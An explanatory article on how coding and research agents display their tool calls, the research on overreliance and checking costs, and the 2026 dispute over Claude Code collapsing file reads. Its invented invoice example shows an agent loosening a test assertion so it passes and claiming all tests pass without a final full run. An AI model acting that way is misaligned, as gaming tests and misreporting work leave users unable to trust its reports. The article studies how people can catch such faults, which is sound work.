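# How much of an AI agent's work to show: collapsed tool calls, step summaries and session logs in coding and research agents

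## What an agent does and what reaches the screen

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, in ordinary language. The agent then searches the code, reads and edits files, and runs commands until the model writes a closing message. A research agent works on a question in the same way, searching the web, opening pages and writing a report with sources. Widely used coding agents include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Several chat products offer research agents under the name "deep research".

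An agent can take dozens or hundreds of steps to finish one task. Its developers decide which steps the screen shows in full, which it collapses into a single line, and which it omits. Anyone who has to check the work depends on that decision, because they can't find an error in a step the screen omits.

### The loop

An agent run is everything an agent does between receiving a task and giving its final answer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's agent carries one out:

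1. The program sends the model the user's task, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a final message or with a tool call, which is one request to act (read a file, run a command, fetch a page) with its inputs.
3. If the reply contains a tool call, the program executes it and appends the tool result, meaning whatever the tool returned, to the text it has already sent.
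4. The program queries the model again with the longer text, and repeats this until a reply contains no tool call.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it stops.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building Claude Code's loop into other programs, gives a small example. The task is to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It requests reads of the source file and its test file, then an edit and a second test run, which passes. After these five tool calls, the user gets a one-sentence closing message saying that the bug is fixed and all three tests pass. The model wrote that message; no program derived it from the test output. It is accurate in this case because the second test run came after the edit.

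Vendors define "turn" differently, which matters to anyone reading their logs. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply. Anthropic uses it for one pass through the loop, as does GitHub's *The agent loop*, so a single user message typically leads to several turns.

The transcript is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The program has to hold most of it even if no one reads it, because the model receives the accumulated history on every pass. That history can be incomplete for two reasons. First, a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When a long run approaches that limit, Anthropic's kit replaces the older history with a summary, though a developer can have the program archive the full transcript first. Second, subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the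 task, return only their final responses, so the main agent's history contains their conclusions but not the steps that led to them.

### From event to row

A trace is the account of an agent's steps that a product shows the user, in any amount of detail. A second piece of software, called the client or interface, displays it. The client can be a terminal program, a panel in a code editor or a web page.

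Chen (2026) explains in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that Codex's core program emits a stream of low-level events, which a layer named the App Server translates into a small set of notifications that an interface can draw directly. Each message, command or file change is an "item" with its own life cycle. When the model requests a test run, the client receives a notification that the item has started and can draw a row at once. If the command needs approval, the server sends a request and waits for the client's response. Output can arrive in pieces, and a last notification marks the item as complete and carries its final content. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* also lists a notification that carries the combined diff of every file change so far, showing line by line what was added and removed.

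Codex's terminal program, editor extension, desktop application and web version all run on the same core but can display its events differently. Two people can therefore give Codex the same task and see different traces.

A client can also choose not to receive some details. OpenAI lets a client turn off specific types of notification for a connection. When a client pages through the history of a stored conversation, it can request the items in full, in summarized form (the default) or not at all. Anthropic gives developers a similar choice. A program that handles only the result message gets the final text and the cost. If it also handles the model's messages, it can show which tools the model called, but it can show their results only if it handles a third type of message.

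A "done" mark can mean that the agent's loop has ended or that the model claims to have completed the task, depending on which event the client displays. GitHub's command-line agent sends one signal whenever the loop ends and another, with an optional summary, only if the model declares the task complete. In the agent's unattended mode, if the loop ends without that declaration, the program inserts a message in the user's name telling the model to continue, so the log may contain an instruction that no user typed.

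Most of these products keep a session log, a stored record of a run that a user can open during or after it. Copilot's command-line agent writes its events to a file on the user's disk, and Codex saves its conversations the same way. The log matters most with background agents, which work unattended, usually on a remote machine, and have their work reviewed at the end. Chen writes that the web version of Codex runs in a container on a server and keeps working after the user closes the browser tab, and that a later session can reconnect and catch up.

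### What two protocols carry

Codex's App Server serves one agent, while two open protocols are designed to connect many agents to many interfaces. The fields in these protocols are a good guide to what information an interface can receive from an agent.

The Agent User Interaction Protocol (AG-UI) comes from the team behind CopilotKit, according to Pydantic AI's *Agent User Interaction (AG-UI) Protocol*. In the protocol, as described in AG-UI's *Events*, a tool call reaches the interface as a start event with the tool's name, then one or more events with its arguments, an end event, and a result event with the output. Optional "step" events can mark a phase of the work, but they carry little more than a name.

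Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, started the Agent Client Protocol, and JetBrains, which also makes programming editors, now supports it (InfoQ, 2026). In the protocol's *Tool Calls*, each call has a title for human readers and a kind, such as read, edit, delete, search, execute or fetch. It can also include a status, the file locations it touches, the content it produced, and the raw input and output. A file change can be sent as a diff with the path, the old text and the new text.

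| To check a step, a person needs | AG-UI | Agent Client Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The tool or type of action | Tool name | Kind |
| The target: file path, search pattern, command or web address | Arguments | Locations, raw input |
| What came back | Result event | Content, raw output |
| Whether the call succeeded | No field of its own; the result text may tell | Status: pending, in progress, completed or failed |
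| What changed in a file | Arguments of the edit call | Diff with old and new text |

An interface that prints "Read 14 files" has usually received all fourteen paths, and its designers chose to show only the count. But an agent can send just a label, because the Agent Client Protocol requires only an identifier and a title. In version 2 of the protocol, a diff must list the changed files but can omit the text of the changes. AG-UI also lets an agent send the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which the client stores and forwards but cannot read.

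Users have some reason to distrust a tool call's title. The Agent Client Protocol's own sample title, "Reading configuration file", would fit any configuration file in a project. The protocol's current security advice is that clients should present the title as text written by the agent, describe the operation from the structured fields, and show commands and paths in full.

Two cases confirm that details are often hidden only when the screen is drawn. *Compact Mode Design*, a document for the open-source terminal agent Qwen Code, describes a display setting that each part of the interface checks before it draws. With the setting on, a group of tool calls shrinks to one line, unless one of them has failed or awaits confirmation, the user started the command, or the user is typing into a shell inside the group. The same key turns the setting on and off, and turning it off brings the details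 back, so the program still had them. In the second case, Tessl, a company that distributes add-ons for agents, reported on an independent developer who was tired of Claude Code hiding details in the terminal. He built a viewer that reads Claude Code's logs on the user's own disk and reconstructs the file reads, searches and edits from them.

### Four ways to lose detail

The default view is what a user sees without pressing a key, clicking or changing a setting. It can leave out detail in four ways, and the person checking the agent's work loses something different in each case.

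- Grouping puts several steps on one line, as in Claude Code's "Read 3 files". The number survives. The targets go, and often the order as well.
- Truncating cuts a long result to its first or last lines. The step and its target stay, but a warning in the middle of the output does not.
- Summarizing replaces steps with a step summary, a sentence or label written by a program or by a model. A program that counts calls can hardly misdescribe them. When a model writes the label, the label is one more statement that may be wrong.
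- Leaving out removes a step without a trace. Nothing on the screen tells the user that there was anything to look for.

Collapsing is grouping or truncating that the user can undo by expanding the shortened line. It follows the general design principle of progressive disclosure, which is to show a little first and more on request. A collapsed line shows that something is hidden, but an omitted step can appear only in the session log, where only someone who already has a reason to search would find it.

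### Five levels of detail

It helps to sort traces by how much they keep:

1. Final answer only. The user sees the model's closing message.
2. Counts. The screen adds totals by type of action, such as "Read 14 files".
3. Named targets. Each call has its own row, in order, with the file path, search pattern, command or web address.
4. Calls with shortened results and diffs. Each row also shows part of what came back, and every edit shows the lines it changed.
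5. Full transcript. Every message, input and result appears at full length.

One screen can mix levels of detail, such as showing diffs for edits but only a count of reads. The level then has to be judged for each type of step.

### An invented example: 34 tool calls

The following example is invented. A company's software imports invoices, and for British customers it swaps day and month, so 03/04/2025 becomes 4 March instead of 3 April. A user asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent makes 34 tool calls: 14 file reads, 6 searches, 5 edits, 7 shell commands and 2 page fetches. None of them fails. The agent ends with the message "Fixed the date parsing in the importer. All tests pass."

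The run has three faults. The agent read and based its repair on `date_format.py`, an old module that the software no longer uses, instead of the similarly named `date_formats.py`, which it uses now. The agent also loosened a test so that it passes with any date, not only the correct one. Finally, the agent last ran the full test suite before its final edit, so nothing in the run supports the claim about all tests.

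At level 1 the user has the closing message, which mentions none of this. Level 2 adds the five totals, and they would be the same if the agent had read the right module, left the test alone and run the full suite last. At level 3 the relevant rows look like this:

```
 9  Read   importer/date_format.py
26  Edit   tests/test_importer.py
30  Run    pytest
33  Edit   importer/importer.py
34  Run    pytest tests/test_importer.py
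```

Level 4 opens row 26 and shows the diff:

```
- assert parse("03/04/2025") == date(2025, 4, 3)
+ assert isinstance(parse("03/04/2025"), date)
```

| Fault | First visible at | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Read the wrong module | Level 3, named targets | Row 9 names `date_format.py`, and no row names `date_formats.py` |
| Loosened the assertion | Level 4, shortened results and diffs | The removed and added lines in row 26 |
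| Claimed that all tests pass | Level 3, named targets | The full run in row 30 precedes the edit in row 33 |

Readers may not notice an error even when it is visible. The wrong module differs from the right one by a single letter, in a list of 14 file names, and only someone who knows the project can tell from the list which one is in use. If a comment far down in the old file marks it as retired, someone who doesn't know the project could learn this at level 5, where the whole file appears, but not at level 4 if the screen cuts the result after a few lines.

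Level 3 does hint at the loosened test, because row 26 shows that the agent edited a test file. The edit is a reason to look but doesn't prove a fault, since a good repair often changes tests too.

Whether the user can see the third fault depends on two details of the display. First, the rows must stay in order. A screen that sorts them into "edits" and "commands" hides the problem even if it names every target. In Anthropic's kit, read-only tools can run in parallel, but edits and shell commands run one at a time, so their order is reliable. Second, the commands must appear in full. Row 30 runs the whole test suite and row 34 runs only the file with the loosened assertion, but a label such as "Ran tests" would make the two look the same. No level of detail can show whether all tests pass on the final code, because the agent never ran the full suite on it. The user has to run the suite again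 to find out.

All 34 calls ran without error, so Qwen Code's rule of opening a group when a call fails would not have helped. Under the Agent Client Protocol, each call would have the status "completed", including the one that read the wrong file.

A user who accepts this repair shows overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Five of the 34 calls, listed in the rows above, are evidence steps for the three faults, which means a person needs their content to check how the agent reached its answer. The full transcript also contains these five, but among 29 other calls and the complete text of 14 files. This increases the verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to find out whether an output is right.

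## What a check costs and when people skip it

A person who gets an answer from an AI system can accept it, check it, or redo the task without help. Accepting takes no effort, so if checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer. The effort of checking therefore helps predict overreliance. With agents, that effort depends heavily on how the screen presents the evidence, because a user may have to search for the evidence before reading it.

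To catch the loosened test in the date-format example, the user has to find the edit among 34 rows, open its diff and see what is wrong with the new assertion. A better display can shorten the search but does little for the last step, which takes some knowledge of Python and of the bug. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific work, where a skim settles some questions and others require close attention to the argument's logic. It adds that an author structures an argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it. Similarly, a vendor designs a trace's layout once, and a poor layout makes more work for every user who checks a run.

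### Five experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that overreliance is largely a choice. Earlier researchers had often attributed it to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. On this account, people weigh, consciously or not, the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from a right answer, and they rely on the AI when engaging isn't worth it.

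Five online studies tested this with 731 people in total. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had reached alone in pilot tests. Overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions that a participant accepted. Someone guessing at random would have accepted 25% of them.

Some participants also got an explanation, which was the AI's path to its exit. One version highlighted the path on the maze, and another listed the same moves in words at the side. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it that far could see the mistake.

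| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), and whether the suggestion came with a highlighted path | With suggestions alone, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. The path reduced it only on hard mazes |
| 2 | 340, half of them from Study 1 | Highlighted or written path | Less overreliance with the highlight, on medium and hard mazes |
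| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | Five displays on hard mazes, one of which turned the path blue after it crossed a wall | Average overreliance of 0% among the 15 people who saw the blue path |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each hard maze solved | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much of a 100-credit reward people would give up to get the path | About 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than a written one |

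Study 1 fits the account fairly well. A highlighted line saves no time on a small maze, where a person can find the exit about as quickly as they can follow the line, but it saves a long search on a 50×50 maze. The researchers also predicted an effect on medium mazes and didn't find one. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. This is plausible, but it is an easy explanation to give afterwards because the theory doesn't specify in advance how hard a maze must be.

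Study 2 matters most for designing a trace. The highlighted and written paths contained the same information and differed only in how much effort they took to use. In an unplanned analysis, people with the written path accepted as many wrong suggestions as people with no path. A display can therefore contain all the evidence and still not help the person checking, if they have to work out how each item corresponds to what they are looking at.

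The setting favoured explanations in ways that agent work does not. Every path accurately showed what the AI had done, every mistake appeared as a crossed wall, and the bonus for a correct answer never exceeded $0.50. Several participants also found the mazes fun. Most of the reported effects are estimates from a statistical model, so they show the direction of an effect more than how many errors people caught. The 0% in Study 3 comes from a small exploratory group.

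### Explanations that did not help

In other experiments, explanations left people no better at catching errors, and sometimes worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), one of the most careful of these, had crowdworkers judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Each condition had around 100 people. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the exam questions.

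People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were 89% accurate on the beer reviews, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's choice made no real difference on average (88%). But explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right, so they helped when the recommendation was correct and hurt when it was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret these results using their own account, saying that the reviews were easy enough to judge without help and that the arguments for the exam questions took too much work to assess.

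*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tried a different remedy, making people think before they could rely on the AI. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. To prompt thought, three other designs required participants either to click to see the suggestion, to decide before seeing it, or to wait 30 seconds for it.

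When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% of the time in the designs that forced them to think. The share who found the right ingredient on those meals was 8% with the ordinary designs and 27% with the designs that forced thought, compared with 49% among people who had no AI. For the full decision, which covered both the ingredient and its replacement, the drop in overreliance was too small to be statistically reliable. Across all meals, the two kinds of design performed about equally well.

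The click-to-see design hid the AI's answer behind a click, so that people formed their own view first. A coding agent that prints "All tests pass" above a row of collapsed steps shows the answer immediately and hides the evidence instead, so the click-to-see design doesn't support collapsing tool calls.

More detail can even make a large mistake harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. The model added up amounts for features of the apartment, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants could see these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features in some conditions and eight in others, but everyone saw all eight features of the apartment.

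In the first experiment, a model priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the model's workings stayed closer to that price than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels. The researchers suspected that people had too much information and overlooked the odd layout because they were busy with the figures. Their fourth experiment supports this, because the difference practically disappeared once a line of text pointed out that the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, people first made their own estimates without the model, and those who later saw its workings corrected it better than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

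### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) offers a way to reconcile these results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the answer is correct. The highlighted maze path does this, but a list of the words that most influenced a verdict on a beer review doesn't, because it describes how the AI reached its verdict without showing whether the verdict is right.

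They compare the useful cases to a well-known class of problems in computer science, whose answers can be slow to find but are quick to check. One example is deciding whether a set of points joined by lines can be coloured with three colours so that no two joined points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long search, but checking a finished one only means looking at each line once. In the same way, the AI can search the maze and the person only has to follow its path. But a failed check doesn't always show that the answer is wrong. If the path goes through a wall, the AI's reasoning failed, but another path to the same exit might still exist.

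To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not. In the remaining three, which include both tasks from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, they did, but people also achieved this with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations "enable verification" when the results were already known, and they describe verifiability as a matter of degree.

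Fok and Weld think it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's actual reasoning. That is reasonable for a maze, where anyone can test the path against the walls, but it holds only partly for agents. The claim "the importer now reads 03/04/2025 as 3 April" is about the code, and the user can test it without knowing about the run. The claim "all tests pass" is also about the run, so a user who doesn't want to repeat the tests needs an accurate record of which commands the agent ran and when.

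### What language models changed

These experiments mostly used simple classifiers or simulated AIs. Language models, by contrast, write fluent justifications for nearly everything and can attach links. Checking is also feasible more often now. According to *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), users of older decision aids often could not verify a recommendation when they needed to decide, whereas a chatbot user can quickly look a fact up elsewhere.

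In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues measured how people respond to explanations and source links. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictitious model answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three clickable sources.

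| What came with the answer | People agreed with correct answers | People agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers look more persuasive than the correct ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the meaningful comparison is within each column. Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful aid should. People accepted more of the wrong answers when they saw an explanation with the sources than when they saw the sources alone.

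Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the Brazil question was "yes", but the population figures put Brazil at about half of the continent's total. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Readers can spot a contradiction without looking anything up, much as they can spot the path through the wall. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

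In the same study, people spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.08 minutes when sources were available but they didn't click. On questions where the model was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People who click may be more careful to begin with, which could explain part of the difference. Most people, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. The study used real and mostly accurate sources, which a research agent does not always supply.

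*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people mostly can't tell from the wording which answers are doubtful, so they can't use it to decide which ones to check. In the main experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o and estimated how likely each was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. The models' own internal probabilities, which users don't see, were higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78% of the time.

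Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When the researchers had the models express doubt in line with their internal probabilities, people got better at estimating whether the models were right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. All three models are old, and newer ones may word their answers differently. The result is still a reason not to judge a trace by how well informed users feel after reading it.

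Checking does not always prevent overreliance. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but overreliance on the chatbot persisted. Some people accepted answers without checking because they trusted chatbots in general, and others asked the chatbot to confirm its own claim.

All these studies concern single answers, and there is much less evidence about agent runs, which may contain dozens of steps. The studies do identify the quantities that matter.

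### A rule for deciding whether to check

Those quantities fit into a short rule. It is a simplification of the cost-benefit account, and none of the studies tested it. Let

- *p* be the chance that the output contains an error;
- *q* be the chance that the check finds the error, if there is one;
- *L* be the loss if the error goes unnoticed;
- *c* be the cost of the check.

With *L* and *c* both in minutes, a user who doesn't check can expect to lose *p* × *L*. A user who checks pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, so the total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Checking is the better choice when the second total is smaller, which reduces to

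*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

The maze studies changed the terms one at a time. Highlighting the path lowered *c*, and turning it blue after it crossed a wall also brought *q* close to 1. The larger bonus raised *L*.

Suppose that one run in ten contains an error (*p* = 0.1) and that a missed error takes an hour to repair (*L* = 60). These figures, and those for *q* and *c* below, are invented.

| Check | *q* | *c* (minutes) | Expected saving when *L* = 60 | Worth it? | Loss at which it starts to pay |
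|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the named targets | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 minutes | Yes | 17 minutes |
| Read the diff | 0.6 | 4 | 3.6 minutes | No, just | 67 minutes |
| Read the full transcript | 0.8 | 15 | 4.8 minutes | No | 188 minutes |

Reading the full transcript finds the most errors but saves the least time per minute spent checking. It becomes worthwhile if a missed error wastes ten hours instead of one, as it might when wrong invoices go out to customers. With *L* = 600, 15 minutes of reading saves an expected 48 minutes. But checking the diff takes 4 minutes and saves 36, so reading the transcript instead gains only one more minute overall. A user who could do a quicker check should compare the extra time saved with the extra time spent.

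The margins are narrow enough for small design decisions to matter. Reading the diff misses the break-even point by 0.4 minutes, so a layout that saved the reader half a minute would make it worthwhile. Checking the named targets is worthwhile now, but if the file names sit behind collapsed lines and opening them all takes another minute and a half, *c* rises from 0.5 to 2 minutes and the check is no longer worthwhile. A user who then stops looking is making a reasonable choice, because the product has made the check take more time than it is worth to them, even though it removed no information.

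The invented values of *q* may well be too high. In the study by Kim and colleagues, when the model's answer was wrong, people who opened a source still answered incorrectly 63% of the time.

### Do better models justify hiding more?

One argument for showing less is that models make fewer mistakes than they used to, so users have less to look for. The rule supports this argument if nothing else changes. If *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the expected saving from scanning the named targets drops to 0.36 minutes, less than the half minute the scan takes. None of the three checks is then expected to save more time than it takes.

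But people also give better models larger tasks. An agent that works for hours can build a lot on an early mistake, and a user who was away will find it late. If *L* rises to 600 minutes while *p* falls to 0.02, the expected loss from not checking doubles from 6 minutes to 12. If the checks take as long as before, checking the named targets would be worthwhile again, with an expected saving of 3.6 minutes for 0.5 minutes of checking. Reading the diff would also be worthwhile (7.2 minutes saved for 4 spent), though it was not with the weaker model.

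Longer runs can also undo some of the fall in *p*. If each step has a 0.3% chance of introducing an error that survives to the end, a run of 34 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. If the chance per step falls to 0.1% but the run grows to 340 steps, the figure rises to about 29%. This assumes that the errors are independent. Agents correct many of their own mistakes, and the calculation counts only those that remain. How *p* and *L* are changing has to be measured, and the answer will differ between a quick script and a payment system.

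But a longer run also takes longer to check. If 34 named targets take half a minute to scan, 340 take about five minutes, which is more than the 3.6 minutes that checking saves. Better models are therefore a reason to leave hundreds of routine rows out of the default view, but not to make the evidence hard to reach. When rare errors become serious, the most useful display keeps checks short as the run grows by bringing forward the few steps a person would need to see.

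### Where the rule falls short

The rule treats *p* as known, but users have to guess it. Steyvers and colleagues found that people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Someone who believes that 2% of runs contain an error, when the true figure is 10%, will skip the named targets, saving half a minute but losing an expected 1.8 minutes. If a long, orderly list of steps raises a user's confidence the way a long explanation does, it makes checking seem less necessary while making it more laborious. To guess well, users need some record of how often an agent's past runs on similar tasks were wrong.

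People can misjudge *q* just as easily. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier work on scientific programming, in which one of the most common checks is looking over the shape and contents of a data set by eye. One study presents this as a check that works, and another presents it as a cause of overconfidence in wrong results. Someone who has skimmed a diff may likewise feel that they have reviewed it. The review also describes deciding when and how thoroughly to check as mentally demanding in itself, and the rule leaves out that effort.

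The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which can lead someone to reject good work or spend an hour looking for a fault that isn't there. And an average loss is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that could delete a customer database. Many people would rightly spend more on checking than they expect to save in order to rule that out.

The person who spends *c* on a check is often not the person who bears *L*. A developer with a deadline saves four minutes by skipping the diff, and a colleague loses an hour next month. *L* is close to zero for that developer, so skipping makes sense for them. Study 4 of the maze experiments suggests that people respond when a right answer is worth more to them, so part of the remedy lies with managers rather than the interface.

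Colleagues also copy each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) explores this in a computer simulation, without data from real people. When simulated users could see others relying on AI output unchecked, checking collapsed, and making checks easier did not reduce the resulting losses. Making checks visible led nearly all of them to check again. A team could easily try this by having reviewers record what they opened before approving an agent's change.

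## How much Claude Code shows in the terminal, and how to change it

Claude Code used to show every user the named targets, and scanning them was the easiest of the three checks compared above. Version 2.1.20, which Anthropic released in early 2026, replaced them in the default view with lines such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)" and "Searched for 1 pattern". In screenshots published by Tessl, the older screen lists `package.json`, `tsconfig.json` and `README.md`, with the number of lines the agent read in each, while the newer one gives only the number of files.

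### Why users wanted the file names

The complaints reached Hacker News (2026), a discussion site for programmers, on 11 February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered there under the name bcherny, and developers replied by describing how they had used the missing lines.

One of the most specific comments came from a chief technology officer, who described codebases where files containing the word "payment" can belong to quite different parts of the business. At least once a day they saw a model start looking in the wrong part, which they blamed on their own hasty prompts. They wanted to see what Claude was reading in the first three seconds, before they turned to another task, often in a separate Claude session.

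A check like this is less useful later in the run. In the invented invoice example, the agent reads the retired module at call 9 of 34. A user who notices then can prevent the remaining 25 calls, rather than finding out at the end and having to redo the repair.

Another developer told Cherny that seeing the file names had often been a cue to interrupt and add context, which saved thousands of tokens and left more room in the context window. A third watched for the agent to start searching a whole directory tree for information it had lost when the program summarized its history. This user would press Esc to stop it, but would have preferred the agent to ask.

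Some people wanted to see the file names when they looked back over the agent's work. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an unofficial patch for Claude Code, puts them back into the collapsed line, as in "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". According to its description, Claude Code shows the targets briefly while the calls are running and drops them when the row collapses. Without the patch, a user could therefore spot a wrong file in the terminal only while the calls were running. For more than three files, the patch prints only the last name and the number of others. If all 14 reads in the invoice example fell on one line, the retired module would be hidden in "+ 13 more" unless the agent read it last.

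The chief technology officer also raised security, arguing that with rogue behaviour by agents in the news, Anthropic should let people see by default where an agent gets its context. A count doesn't show this, because "Read 1 file" appears whether the agent opens a file of passwords or a README.

Several commenters asked what anyone could do with the number, and one suggested that a spinner would be just as informative. Cherny answered that the team wanted users to keep some understanding of what the model was doing, and that future models might justify hiding more but the current ones did not yet. Users can see from the count that the agent is reading, not editing, and that it has not stalled, but they can't see whether it is on the right track, which is what the commenters had asked about.

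### Anthropic's reasons

Cherny mainly argued that runs had become much longer. When Claude Code came out, he wrote, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days, so the average conversation contained far more tool calls. These are hard to display in a terminal, which has one font size and uneven support for colour, and some terminals draw text very slowly. The team had used the new display internally for over a month before releasing it, and Cherny said most users preferred it. He conceded that it had not worked well for some users, and said he had since released several rounds of changes.

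The point about longer runs is a good one, since scanning the targets takes longer as the run grows. Cat Wu, the head of product for Claude Code, described the early days similarly in an interview with Simon Willison. She used to monitor every small thing the agent tried to do and often refused it permission to continue. But her objections were about which files the model had checked, so her account also shows how file names were useful.

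Slow terminals explain why Claude Code limited what Ctrl+O shows, but not why a line about three files can't name all three, since a few paths add little text. Long runs don't explain that either. Ctrl+O used to open all the messages in a conversation, and Cherny said this made slow terminals stutter. One user found that it now gave detail for only the last four messages and required another key to see the rest. Critics replied that terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades, and blamed the way Claude Code draws its interface. One proposed writing the conversation to a file and opening it in `less`, a standard program for paging through long text. Cherny said a recent rewrite of the drawing code would let Ctrl+O show more messages, and Anthropic later added something close to the critic's proposal.

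It is hard to know how much weight to give "most users preferred", because Cherny published no figures and did not say how the team had measured the preference. People who test a product inside the company that makes it may differ from its customers. The critics' evidence is no more representative, because people with a complaint are more likely to comment. The GitHub issue about the file names had 184 reactions when the patch's developer described it, a small number for a widely used product. Neither side measured errors, and a shorter display can be more pleasant to use but make a wrong file harder to notice.

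### Verbose mode changes its meaning

Anthropic kept the counts as the default and changed the existing verbose mode to bring the file paths back. As Cherny described it in February, verbose mode shows which files the agent reads but not the model's thinking or the output of hooks (scripts a user sets to run at certain points). The next day's release was to remove full subagent output too. Ctrl+O shows the output removed from verbose mode. Users can turn on verbose mode under `/config` or by starting the program with `claude --verbose`.

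The old name, verbose mode, confused some commenters, who kept arguing against the version they remembered, which had filled the screen with material they didn't want. When one of them suggested that a new name would have confused fewer people, Cherny agreed that the team probably should have renamed it.

Since 14 April, Claude Code has displayed a "verbose" indicator whenever a user opens the detailed transcript with Ctrl+O, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). This has added to the confusion, because "verbose" now refers both to a modest setting that adds file paths and to a view of nearly everything. Anyone who advises others to "turn on verbose" should say which one they mean.

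Many developers in the thread had asked for finer control, such as separate switches for thoughts, file reads, commands and subagents. Programs that keep technical logs commonly offer this kind of control. Cherny called one version a cool idea, but over the following months Anthropic mostly added whole views rather than separate switches.

Settings like these can change quickly. Anthropic listed nine releases between 13 and 18 April. After an update, a user can check the setting in under a minute by asking the agent to read two known files and seeing whether their paths appear.

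### When the screen is spoken

Collapsing tool calls took more away from people who use screen readers, programs that speak the text on a display. One user, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, told Cherny that screen reader users can't glance at a terminal, and that text that isn't spoken doesn't exist for them. From "Read 3 files", this user couldn't know what the agent was doing with their code. Verbose mode, as they knew it, read out subagent transcripts, thinking and full file contents. The file paths had given them a usable amount of detail, and without those they had to choose between "no information" and "all information".

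If each path or line takes two seconds to hear and each file has 200 lines (both invented figures), hearing the paths of the 14 reads in the invoice example takes about half a minute. Hearing the files in full takes more than an hour and a half.

Cherny replied that the redefined verbose mode did what this user wanted. The user asked whether the screen reader would read out only the paths or other text as well, since listeners have to hear any extra text in sequence. In March, Hinderer (2026) described another problem in *Call for commenting on GitHub about a Claude Code inaccessibility issue*. Claude Code drew its own cursor, which screen readers could not easily follow, so users typing a prompt couldn't tell where in the text they were. Users had reported this three times on Anthropic's GitHub page, and each report was closed and locked.

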